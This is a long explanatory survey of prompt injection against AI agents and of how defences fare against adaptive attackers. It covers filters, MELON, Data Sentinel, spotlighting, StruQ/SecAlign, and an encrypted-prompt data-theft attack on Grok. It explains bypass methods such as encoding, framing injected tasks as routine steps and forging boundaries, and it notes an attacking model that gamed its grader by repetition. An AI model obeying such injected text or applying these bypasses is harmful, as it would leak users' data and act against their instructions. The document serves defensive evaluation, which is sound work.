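Gradient attacks are poorly suited to text because a word, unlike a pixel, can't be changed by a tiny amount. It can only be swapped for another word, often with unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues note that the best-known gradient method uses 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens. They consider current gradient attacks unreliable and used them on only one defence.

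RL-Hammer and PISmith use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the attacking model's weights and needs only responses from the target. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacking model the methods section of each defence's paper, applying Kerckhoffs's assumption that the attacker knows how the defence works. The model had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each case.

Search improves the candidate injections without changing the attacking model's weights. Nasr and colleagues kept a pool of past injections and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite a sample of the better ones at each step. A second model graded each attempt from 1 to 10, because a record of only success or failure would have given the search almost no guidance early on. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that a search of this general kind had a 45.2% success rate on the small open model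 Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for a gradient-based attack.

Automated scores can be misleading, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. One of their attacking models had learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase until the target was likely to echo it, which revealed nothing about the defence.

People run the loop too, by reading what the agent did and thinking of a better attack. They make far fewer attempts than a program, but they can change the whole idea behind the attack from one attempt to the next.

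### The precedent of image classifiers

Machine-learning researchers had already met this problem in programs that recognise images. An attacker can make such a program mistake a cat for a lorry by altering the image too slightly for anyone to notice. Many researchers proposed defences and reported high robustness. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images. The following year, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some defences only obscured the gradients that standard attacks use to find images that fool the program. Those images still existed, and an attack that worked around the obstruction found them.

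Researchers then began to test their own defences against adaptive attacks. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke thirteen defences whose developers had done this, but with attacks that were poorly adapted to the defence. A developer's claim to have tested against adaptive attacks is therefore weak evidence until the reader knows who ran the attacks and how hard they tried.

Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. A standard algorithm that needs little compute finds attacks on image classifiers better than any person can. No such algorithm exists for text, so a failed automated attack on a language model is weaker evidence that the model is robust.

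### Eight defences, then twelve

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect injection, including detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing of the retrieved text, and further training of the model. They used 100 cases from an existing benchmark and two agents, built on Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Their adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half the cases against every defence they tested on each agent. The Llama agent had carried out the injected task in only 9% of cases when it had no defence and the attack used no optimised string.

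These attacks required white-box access to the agent and the defence, and both models were small even by the standards of the time. Zhan and colleagues also tested each defence alone, so their results don't show how well a combination of defences would work.

The larger study is *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The preprint covers twelve defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Three rely on prompts, three train the model, four are filters, and two, including MELON, rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. For each defence, the team followed the original evaluation where it could and chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work.

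The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and 71% of the time against the most resistant, a filter. One of the broken defences, Data Sentinel, had passed its developers' own adaptive tests, much like the thirteen image defences.

Comparing these results with those for undefended models shows whether a defence helped at all. The search always succeeded against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a defence that lowered the success rate to 95% achieved little. Against GPT-5 Mini, the rate was 75% with no defence and between 47% and 81% with one. Some defences therefore reduced the risk for that model, though the team expects that a larger search budget would have overcome them.

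Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge combined a user task and an injected task from AgentDojo, and participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as their injection ran. Collectively, they defeated every challenge. The automated search covered 29 of the same scenarios and succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries each.

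That comparison favours the human participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded, while the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search beat the other two. Most individual attempts failed. In one challenge, where MELON defended GPT-5, about 1% of submissions worked, which was enough to break it. The participants also did not know that a defence might be present, so they succeeded without the knowledge that an attacker is assumed to have under Kerckhoffs's principle.

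The study provides much less evidence about action limits. The team left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. No experiment of this sort can prove that a defence is robust. According to Nasr and colleagues, the most evaluators can do is try as hard as possible to break the defence and fail.

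### Coding assistants and swarms

Adapting an attack used to require an expert to read the defence's paper, study its code and find the weak assumption. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, gave that job to AI coding assistants such as Claude Code. The assistants read the code of three defences (Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT), found hidden prompts and unstated assumptions, and wrote attacks in ordinary language to exploit them. Attack success rates rose by as much as 50–60%.

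Earlier models were less capable of this. In March 2025, the best agent on *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of image-classifier defences, broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 in real research code, which is messier. These results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Kurakin and colleagues show how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's ability. Their program runs eight teams of two agents, which share notes and a ranking of the best injections so far, and can make at most 320 queries per scenario. When three less capable Gemini models ran the attack on Gemini 4 Argon, none of them broke a single scenario in the first 150 queries. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the same program broke 13% of scenarios in 150 queries and 34% with the full budget. The defended model was the same each time, so a developer who had tested it only with the weaker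 attackers for 150 queries would have reported that it resisted every attack.

So a result can also go out of date without any change to the defence. People were the strongest attackers in the 2025 contest, but Kurakin and colleagues think human testing may now be close to its limit against the best models.

### Do real attackers have this much knowledge and time?

A developer could fairly object that these studies test against an attacker who doesn't exist. The criminal who wants the invoice has no access to the model's weights, cannot read the filter's confidence score, and may see nothing when an attempt fails. Nasr and colleagues do not claim otherwise, because they set out to learn whether the defences could be broken, not how hard that would be.

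Much of this objection fails for any widely sold product. The attacker can open an account, connect their own mailbox, and send it as many malicious emails as they like. They see every failure, while the eventual victim receives only the version that works. Radware developed ShadowLeak by this kind of trial and error. Many developers of defences also publish their methods and code, and some publish the filter itself, which lets an attacker practise against it offline at almost no cost.

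A company's private defence design can leak, and a coding assistant reduces the skill needed to exploit it. An attacker may not need the leak. Ma and colleagues gave their automated attacker no information about which defence was running, and had a language model guess the type of defence from the pattern of successes. The attacker revised each injection for only six rounds. On agents built on GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded more often than AgentDojo's standard attack against four of the five defences that had held that attack's success rate near zero. One filter that had stopped every standard attack missed 28% of the adaptive ones.

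Successful attacks often use few queries, even in studies that allow many. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence.

Still, a weaker attacker succeeds less often. The filter that missed 28% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini missed only 4.6% of those on the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external protections switched on. They used the less capable GLM-5.3 as the attacker, with only 25 queries per scenario, and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios.

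The objection is strongest for a system that outsiders cannot copy or practise on. Suppose a company builds an assistant for its own accounts department, with its own filter, and the assistant never replies to unknown senders. An attacker has to experiment on the real target, learns almost nothing from a failure, and risks alerting someone with each attempt. If the company monitors those attempts and the invoices are worth little, a defence that an expert could break in a hundred tries may be good enough. The protection is weaker if the assistant runs on a commercial model, because the attacker can practise on the model and then only has to guess what the company added.

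At least one defence has withstood an adaptive attacker in testing, though some developers might dismiss the adaptive standard as impossible to meet. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its strategies over hundreds of rounds, trying to extract secrets from a model under nine defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked each response before the user received it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks.

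## Input filters and how they are bypassed

An input filter is usually the easiest defence to add because it runs before the model and requires no change to it. But filters measure different things, and an attacker who knows what a filter measures knows what to avoid in an injection.

### How a filter decides

The simplest filter is a keyword list, which blocks any text that matches patterns for common attack phrases, such as a demand to disregard all earlier instructions. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, ran the patterns of an open-source detector against 8,276 attacks from three published benchmarks. The patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35–45% of the subtler indirect injections, which contained no such phrase.

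A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is. A language model works through the email and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *N* tokens, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 20 means that each token in the text was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent prose scores low, and the near-gibberish that gradient attacks produce scores high. Zhan and colleagues got past a perplexity filter by keeping their attack strings readable. An injection written in ordinary English already has low perplexity, so the filter does not detect it.

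Other developers train a small classifier. According to Nasr and colleagues, the Protect AI detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all small language models of a type called BERT, trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. The classifier scores each text, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Google's Model Armor is a commercial filter whose design is not public.

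A large language model can also be used to detect injections. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) prompts an ordinary model such as GPT-4.1 to decide whether retrieved data contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected text. Code then finds that text in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it, and the agent continues with the rest. Because the detecting model can take the user's request into account, it may flag an instruction to pay someone in a message the user only wanted summarised.

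Two designs look for an injection's effects instead of its appearance. Data Sentinel uses a known-answer test. It tells a separate detector model to repeat a secret key once and ignore the incoming email that follows. If the detector repeats the key, the email passes. If it doesn't, Data Sentinel flags the email, because something in it has presumably diverted the detector. Its developers trained the detector to be easy to divert.

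The other design is MELON, described in the previous section. It would flag the inbox assistant because the assistant tries to forward the invoice whether it is given the user's request or a dummy one.

### Assumptions that an attacker can break

Keyword lists and many classifiers rely on injections looking like commands. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (Pai, 2026) studies injections that merely assert the attacker's conclusion in the document's own professional language. In a report on an investment fund, the planted text might be an added analyst's comment that gives no orders but argues that the official risk rating is too cautious. In Pai's earlier work, standard detectors missed more than 90% of such texts.

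Without any defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored every blatant injection in Pai's 45 synthetic tasks but adopted the attacker's conclusion in 14% of trials with the camouflaged ones. That rate fell to 4% when Claude Haiku first rewrote each document in neutral language. But nobody had written those injections to survive rewriting, so the lower rate is weak evidence of how well the defence would work against an adaptive attacker.

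An attacker can also keep the command but present it as a routine step in the user's task. The planted text might say that the company logs every calendar change in a certain way, or that the assistant must confirm a guest list with someone before showing it. This defeats a filter that looks for conflicts with the user's request, because the injected task appears to serve that request.

Encoding works when the model can read text that the filter can't. The attacker might use another language, deliberate misspellings or base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Nasr and colleagues' automated search tried all of these without anyone suggesting them. A filter can decode common schemes before it checks the text, but the attacker can pick one that the filter's developer didn't include.

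A filter can't catch an injection in text it never scans. The developers of the inbox assistant might scan the body of every message but overlook calendar invitations, attachment names or the descriptions of newly installed tools. A text filter also misses words inside an image.

Splitting an injected task across several items works against filters that judge one item at a time. For example, one email can give an innocent phrase a special meaning and a later email can use that phrase, so that neither contains the whole task. The filter could examine all the messages together, but it would then have to follow connections across the inbox about as well as the assistant does, and remember earlier messages if the assistant does.

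Finally, the attacker can aim text at the filter. A language model acting as judge has to read the attacker's text, which might claim that someone has already approved the message. Shi and colleagues found that a judge can be harder to fool than an agent, though the attacks in their test were addressed to the agent, not the judge. Standard attacks hijacked an undefended agent built on GPT-4.1 in 55% of cases, while the same model, acting as judge, missed only 0.13% of the injections.

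Simpler detectors are also vulnerable to attackers who know how they work. One detector by Munirathinam compares incoming text with known attacks, using a table of words it treats as near-synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none when the attacker could consult the table and choose words outside it.

### Encrypted instructions on a web page

A filter that checks text once assumes that the text will stay the same afterwards. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) describes an attack on Grok, xAI's chatbot, that broke this assumption. Adversa AI sells security software for AI agents, and it published the attack on 20 August 2026 without the working text. The attack runs as follows:

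1. The attacker publishes a web page containing an encrypted block, the key to it and directions for decrypting it.
2. A user asks Grok to summarise the page.
3. A text filter sees only meaningless characters. The key is on the page as well, but the filter doesn't run code, so it cannot use it.
4. Grok decrypts the block in its sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run programs.
5. The attacker's instructions now arrive as the output of Grok's own tool, and no filter checks them again.
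6. Following them, Grok puts the user's name, approximate location, subscription level and side of the conversation into a web address on the attacker's server, and opens it.

A model can decode a simple cipher on its own but cannot decrypt strong encryption, so the attack forces Grok to use its code tool. Adversa AI does not claim that a weaker encoding would have failed.

Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026) reports 20 attempts against Grok 4.5 Fast, of which about 40% succeeded. Most failures happened because Grok decrypted the prompt incorrectly, not because anything detected the attack. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to almost two thirds. The term "zero-click" is slightly overstated, since the attacker still has to get someone to point Grok at the page (SecurityWeek, *Encrypted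 Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, 2026), although the user sees no warning after that.

It is less certain that the encryption defeated a filter. Libero's *Grok, scoperta falla di sicurezza*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, notes that Grok refused the same instructions in plain text, and that Adversa AI could not establish why. A filter may have blocked the plain version, or the model itself may have refused it but trusted the decrypted version because it came from its own tool. Both explanations may be true, and an outside observer would see the same result either way.

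If the filter was at fault, the obvious fix is to check every tool's output as well as every web page. PromptArmor already checks tool results. Adversa AI reports that its own product stopped the same sequence in a coding agent as soon as the decoding produced readable text, though the company has an interest in saying so. Checking tool output would still miss instructions that a model decodes in its own reasoning, because no tool produces output to scan.

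Adversa AI told xAI about the attack on 3 June. The company acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer further messages on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August. A related attack on Google's Gemini, a jailbreak rather than an indirect injection, had become much less successful over the summer, for reasons Adversa AI could not identify.

### How six filters did against an adaptive attacker

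Nasr and colleagues tested all the trained classifiers named above, as well as Model Armor, MELON and Data Sentinel. For the classifiers and Model Armor, the team's automated search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. It omits Data Sentinel because the team tested it on a different benchmark.

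| Filter | User tasks solved, no attack | Success of AgentDojo's standard attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PromptGuard and Model Armor hardly stopped even the standard attack, which anyone can download. PIGuard stopped it completely and was the most effective filter against the search, but the agent then solved only about half as many of its ordinary tasks. This drop is surprising because PIGuard's developers designed it to avoid false alarms on harmless text that happens to contain attack-like words. With GPT-5 Mini as the agent's model, PIGuard reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 49%, but the share of ordinary tasks solved also fell, from 72% to 54%.

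The classifiers and Model Armor failed for much the same reason. Many of the successful injections presented the injected task as a routine step, with nothing plainly harmful in the text and no clear sign of an attempt to override the user. Nasr and colleagues argue that a filter could not flag such text without also flagging a great deal of ordinary text. Judging by their figures, PIGuard and Protect AI already seem to have been flagging a fair amount of ordinary text.

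MELON failed for a different reason, because it does not judge wording. It assumes that an injection will take effect whatever the user has asked for. When the search used no information about MELON, it succeeded 76% of the time against an agent built on Llama-3.3-70B, with injections that happened to work only alongside the user's real request. It reached 95% with injections designed to work this way, which told the agent to behave normally if it was only summarising.

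Data Sentinel works only if text that diverts the main model also diverts the detector from repeating its key. Nasr and colleagues gave the main model one classification task, such as deciding whether a text was positive or negative, and tried to make it do another, such as deciding whether the text was spam. They trained an attacking model with a score that rewarded it when the main model gave the answer the attacker wanted and, with a weight of 1.5, when the detector repeated the key.

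The attack bypassed Data Sentinel every time, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, roughly as well as it would have with no defence. The successful text redefined the model's task so that the user's question became a minor consideration in answering the attacker's. Because the text did not tell the model to abandon its task, the detector kept repeating its key.

Simpler attacks might have raised doubts about Data Sentinel earlier. When Shi and colleagues tested it against AgentDojo's standard attacks, it raised almost no false alarms but missed 49% of the injections.

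### Can a filter be weaker than the model it guards?

A filter has to be cheap, since it checks everything the model reads. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to argue that this economy has an unavoidable cost. They write about prompts that draw harmful output from a model, but the hidden message in their construction could equally be an injected task. The argument has five premises:

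1. The filter runs much faster than the model and cannot see inside it.
2. Innocent prompts vary a great deal, so no single one is very likely.
3. There are time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, with no short cuts.
4. An attacker can encrypt a message with a puzzle's solution and hide both the puzzle and the encrypted message in a prompt that looks innocent.
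5. Some model can find the puzzle in the prompt, solve it and act on the message.

It follows that, for such a model, no filter satisfying the first premise can distinguish the attacker's prompts from innocent ones.

The standard puzzle uses a number *n* that is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. The solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *r* is a given number and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r*, take the remainder, square that, and so on *t* times. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the one before. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can first replace 2^*t* by its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), which is a far smaller number.

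In a toy version, *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. The creator divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. Everybody else has to square 2 ten times, modulo 77, to reach the same 16. If *t* is large enough, the model can finish the squarings in the time it has, but the filter can't.

To hide the puzzle, the attacker exploits the way language models write, which is to draw each token at random according to its probability. The attacker replaces the random draws with the digits of the puzzle and the encrypted message, which also look random. The model could have produced the same text without a hidden message, but a reader who knows the model's probabilities can work backwards from the text to recover the digits.

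The theorem shows that for some models no filter weaker than the model works, but not that every such filter can be beaten. Ball and colleagues had to construct such a model, with the decoding procedure built in. They concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that vulnerabilities which looked artificial on paper have led to real losses before, citing a flaw in Ethereum's smart contracts that cost more than $60 million in 2016.

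Ordinary models also provide some direct evidence. In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) jailbroke four unmodified commercial chat products by exploiting the difference in resources between filter and model. A reasoning model used as the filter detected all of these attacks, but it took up to 70 times as long as a fast classifier. Fairoze and colleagues state that their attack has no formal connection to the theorem. It uses much simpler means, and a filter could in principle learn to recognise any particular version of it.

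Another reply is to give up the first premise and use a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the filter might then replace the model, and that someone would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. These objections make sense if the developer distrusts the model. They are less convincing for prompt injection, where the developer mostly trusts the model but not the mail it reads. A second copy of the same model, with no tools and only one question to answer, may be worth running as a filter. The theorem does not rule this out, but it also does not guarantee that the second copy will answer correctly.

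A defender might instead check the model's output. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, but only where harm is hard to recognise, and they grant that filtering is easy elsewhere. For example, ordinary code can recognise an email to an unapproved address. A subtly false summary is much harder to recognise, so the difficulty remains for attacks that produce one.

### One injection in ten thousand emails

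Filters have another problem, which would exist even if attackers never adapted. Suppose that one email in 10,000 contains an injection, and that a filter detects 95% of injections and flags 1% of clean emails. Out of a million emails:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain an injection | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

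Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged emails contain an injection, or about 0.9%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

(0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

A user who receives a hundred emails a day would see about one false alarm daily and one correct warning every three and a half months, by which time many people would have stopped reading the warnings.

Catching more injections would barely raise the share of flags that are genuine, which would still be about 1% if the filter caught all 100. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more, but it would have to fall to about one clean email in 10,500 for half the flags to be genuine. In Shi and colleagues' results, PromptArmor flagged 0.56% of clean items with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 0.07% with GPT-4o. At one injection in 10,000, about one flag in 57 would be genuine with GPT-4.1 and one in eight with GPT-4o,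 even though GPT-4o missed slightly more injections. Real mail may well be harder to judge than AgentDojo's clean data, which would lower both shares.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the filter does next. PromptArmor deletes the suspicious words and passes on the rest, so a mistake may make the user lose one sentence rather than the whole email. This is an advantage unless the deleted sentence contained the information the user needed.

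### What filters do well

Many attackers will copy an injection from the internet and send it to thousands of people without adapting it, and even a keyword list stops most of the blatant ones. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, yet they still call filters a useful but limited component because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks. A developer can also update a filter the day a new attack appears, without retraining the model behind it.

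PromptArmor has the best published figures of the filters discussed here. On AgentDojo, 55% of injected tasks succeeded under at least one of four standard attacks when the agent had no defence, and none succeeded when PromptArmor used GPT-4.1 as the judge. With another OpenAI model, o4-mini, as the judge, the agent completed 76% of user tasks under attack, compared with 64% with no defence, because it could continue with the user's task once PromptArmor had removed the injection.

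The judge has to be fairly capable. The smallest model Shi and colleagues tried, Qwen3-0.6B, wrongly flagged 63% of clean items. When it reasoned before answering, it instead missed 76% of contaminated ones. A 32-billion-parameter version made almost no errors of either kind. GPT-3.5, an older model, lacked knowledge of prompt injection. Adding a definition to its instructions cut the share of injections it missed from 60% to 16%, but raised its false positive rate from nearly zero to 11%.

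Shi and colleagues also tested PromptArmor against AgentVigil, an adaptive fuzzer that makes many random variations of an attack and keeps those that work. Its five best templates for attacking the defended agent succeeded in only 0.34% of cases. But when the team switched PromptArmor off, the same templates still succeeded in only 37% of cases, while templates that AgentVigil had developed against the undefended agent succeeded in 70%.

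So the adaptive version was a weaker attack. The more likely explanation is that the fuzzer almost never succeeded against PromptArmor and therefore had few successes to select from. Text that gets past the judge may also be inevitably less persuasive to the agent, which would help the defender. AgentVigil also looks for templates that work across many tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search rewrote the injection for each task and used graded feedback on failures. PromptArmor's result is better evidence than a static test would be, but the attacker was not the strongest one available.

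Filters have a better record against dangerous content. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check a model's inputs and outputs for content such as help with making biological or chemical weapons. In early 2025 the company reported that outside testers had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. Fairoze and colleagues point out that encoding-style attacks later defeated the classifiers. Still, few defences against prompt injection have withstood determined attackers for so long.

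That success does not carry over easily to prompt injection. Directions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever writes them and wherever they appear, so a classifier can learn to recognise them from the text alone. Such text is also rare in ordinary use, so a filter can be strict and still rarely block legitimate requests. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction, however, depends on who wrote it and what the user has allowed that person to decide. Ordinary mail is also full of requests, and nearly all of them are legitimate.

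Pai also tested Llama Guard 4, a filter trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. With it in place, the camouflaged injections succeeded in 11–24% of trials on the three models, compared with 14–22% with no defence. An analyst's comment that a fund deserves a lower risk rating contains nothing unsafe, and the only problem with it is that the attacker wrote it.

Showing the filter more context helps up to a point. If the user asked only for a summary, PromptArmor's judge can treat any payment instruction in the mail as an injection. But if the user says, "Deal with whatever the accounts department needs this morning," the assistant is supposed to act on requests in the mail, and a request to send an invoice to the auditors may be what the user meant. The filter would have to determine whether the message came from the accounts department, and whether someone there had pasted in a paragraph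 from a stranger.

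## Separating instructions from data inside the model

A language model can follow instructions in text it was only meant to read, even when nobody is attacking it. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues set up Microsoft's Phi-3 as a simulated email client and instructed it to summarise the user's emails and never act on requests inside them. When one of the user's colleagues, who was planning a team event, asked for a quick reply to confirm that the email had arrived, the model called the function for sending email and confirmed. A filter would not have caught this, because the email was genuine and harmless. The model treated a request addressed to the user as a command addressed to itself. Instruction separation is an attempt to prevent that mistake, whoever wrote the email.

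### A definition and a measure

Zverev and colleagues define separation by whether a model treats the same text differently as an instruction and as data. They describe the model as a function *g* with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Given a task *s*, some data *d* and a short extra instruction *x*, called a probe, the separation score is

sep(*g*) = E[ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

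where *D* measures how much the model's outputs differ when the probe moves from the data to the instructions, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that simply joins its two inputs into one string produces the same outputs either way and scores zero.

Nobody can compute this score exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore use probes that have a one-word answer. In one item, the task is to classify the sentiment of a paragraph about a product launch, and the probe is a question about what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. To get the practical score, they take the items in which the answer appears when the probe is in the instructions, and calculate the share in which it does not appear when the probe is in the data. If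 a model answers 80 of 100 probes placed in the instructions, and also answers 60 of those 80 when they are in the data, its separation score is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%.

The SEP dataset has 9,160 items. GPT-4 scored 20.8% when the instructions were in the system prompt (reserved for the developer) and the data was in the user's message. A carefully chosen prompt raised this to 95.3%, though the model still answered hundreds of probes in the data. Fine-tuning raised the average for seven small open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also cut how often they answered probes in the instructions, where they should answer them, from 67.8% to 50%. All these models are long out of date, but researchers still use the measure.

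A high score doesn't show that a model is secure, because the probes are harmless questions that nobody has adapted to the model. *SecOPD* (2026), which presents a training method aimed at adaptive attacks, runs each SEP item in six attack variants, but these are also fixed in advance. A model that ignored its data completely would also get a perfect practical score, since it would answer every probe in the instructions and none in the data, but it couldn't summarise an email.

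### Marking a boundary and enforcing it

A developer can mark the boundary between instructions and data, or enforce it. Marking shows the model where the data begins and ends. Enforcement makes it impossible for data to act as a command, as parameterised queries do in SQL. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary.

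The defences in the rest of this section all depend on the model responding correctly to a mark. They can fail because the attacker forges the mark, or because the model follows instructions in correctly marked data.

Delimiters, such as a pair of symbols around each email, are the easiest marks to forge. An attacker who learns the symbols can include the closing one in an email, so that the text after it seems to come from the developer. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that delimiters roughly halved the success rate of simple attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But they advise against relying on delimiters, because anyone who knows the system prompt can get round them.

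Hines and colleagues prefer to mark the untrusted text throughout. In datamarking, code replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, and the prompt explains that text marked this way is data. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised 1,000 synthetic documents, datamarking cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1%. Encoding each document in base64 cut the rate to zero, but GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread encoded text, so Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for more capable models.

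Developers can make these marks harder to forge. An attacker can avoid a mark that replaces spaces by writing without spaces, so Hines and colleagues suggest putting the marks at random positions. They also suggest using a new random marker for each request. An attacker has a 1/*N*ᵏ chance of guessing a marker of *k* characters from a set of *N*, which is about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, is a weak choice of encoding because applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker could send a command already in ROT13, and the defence would turn it back into plain English.

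Models may not respect the mark for the intended reason. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a version of spotlighting that inserts a marker every eight characters worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an attack. The model may therefore have failed to read the injection properly rather than recognised it as data.

### When the injected task looks like part of the user's

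Another simple defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the data so that the model is less likely to disregard the request. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Nasr and colleagues describe spotlighting as putting delimiters around the trusted text, but Hines and colleagues mark the untrusted text. If Nasr and colleagues tested a version based on delimiters, they tested the kind that Hines and colleagues had already advised against, and their spotlighting figure is weaker evidence about how well datamarking or encoding works.

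One successful attack on sandwiching presented the injected task as a prerequisite of the user's task, without forging a boundary. For the inbox assistant, an attacker might write that company policy requires a copy of the latest invoice to be sent to an archive address before anyone can summarise the mailbox. Repeating the request for a summary doesn't help, because sending the invoice now looks like a step towards producing it. Random markers wouldn't necessarily help either, because the model could correctly treat the text as data but still accept the stated policy as true and send the invoice.

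### Training the model to respect the boundary

Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions that appear in the data. StruQ reserves special tokens for marking the instructions and the data, and removes those tokens from any incoming text. It then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an injection and the correct response follows only the user's request. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses, one that follows the user's request and one that follows the injection, to make the first more likely relative to the second.

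OpenAI's instruction hierarchy is a way of training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions over the user's, and both over retrieved text. According to *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI uses this method in GPT-4o mini and the GPT-5 series.

StruQ and SecAlign originally reported attack success close to zero, but mostly for one injected task, printing a particular word. Jia and colleagues retested the released models on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarising. The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. The first column covers ordinary tasks, and the others cover injected tasks, where a higher score is better for the attacker.

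| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Ordinary tasks | Hand-written attack | Optimised attack | Optimised attack with imitated boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Both defences stop most of the hand-written attacks but make the model somewhat worse at ordinary work. They do much worse when a gradient method optimises the text between the user's data and the injected task. For the last column, Jia and colleagues also imitated the boundary without using the reserved tokens. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and they built the imitation from permitted tokens with embeddings close to those of the reserved ones. The two columns for optimised attacks are based on only 50 cases, but the attacks scored even higher against SecAlign on a second benchmark,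 made up of multiple-choice questions: 0.72 without the imitation boundary and 0.88 with it.

GPT-4o mini, an older model trained with the instruction hierarchy, did well on ordinary tasks, but the hand-written attack scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the two benchmarks. The hierarchy may partly explain why the newer GPT-5 Mini resisted AgentDojo's standard attack, though it did not stop Nasr and colleagues' search.

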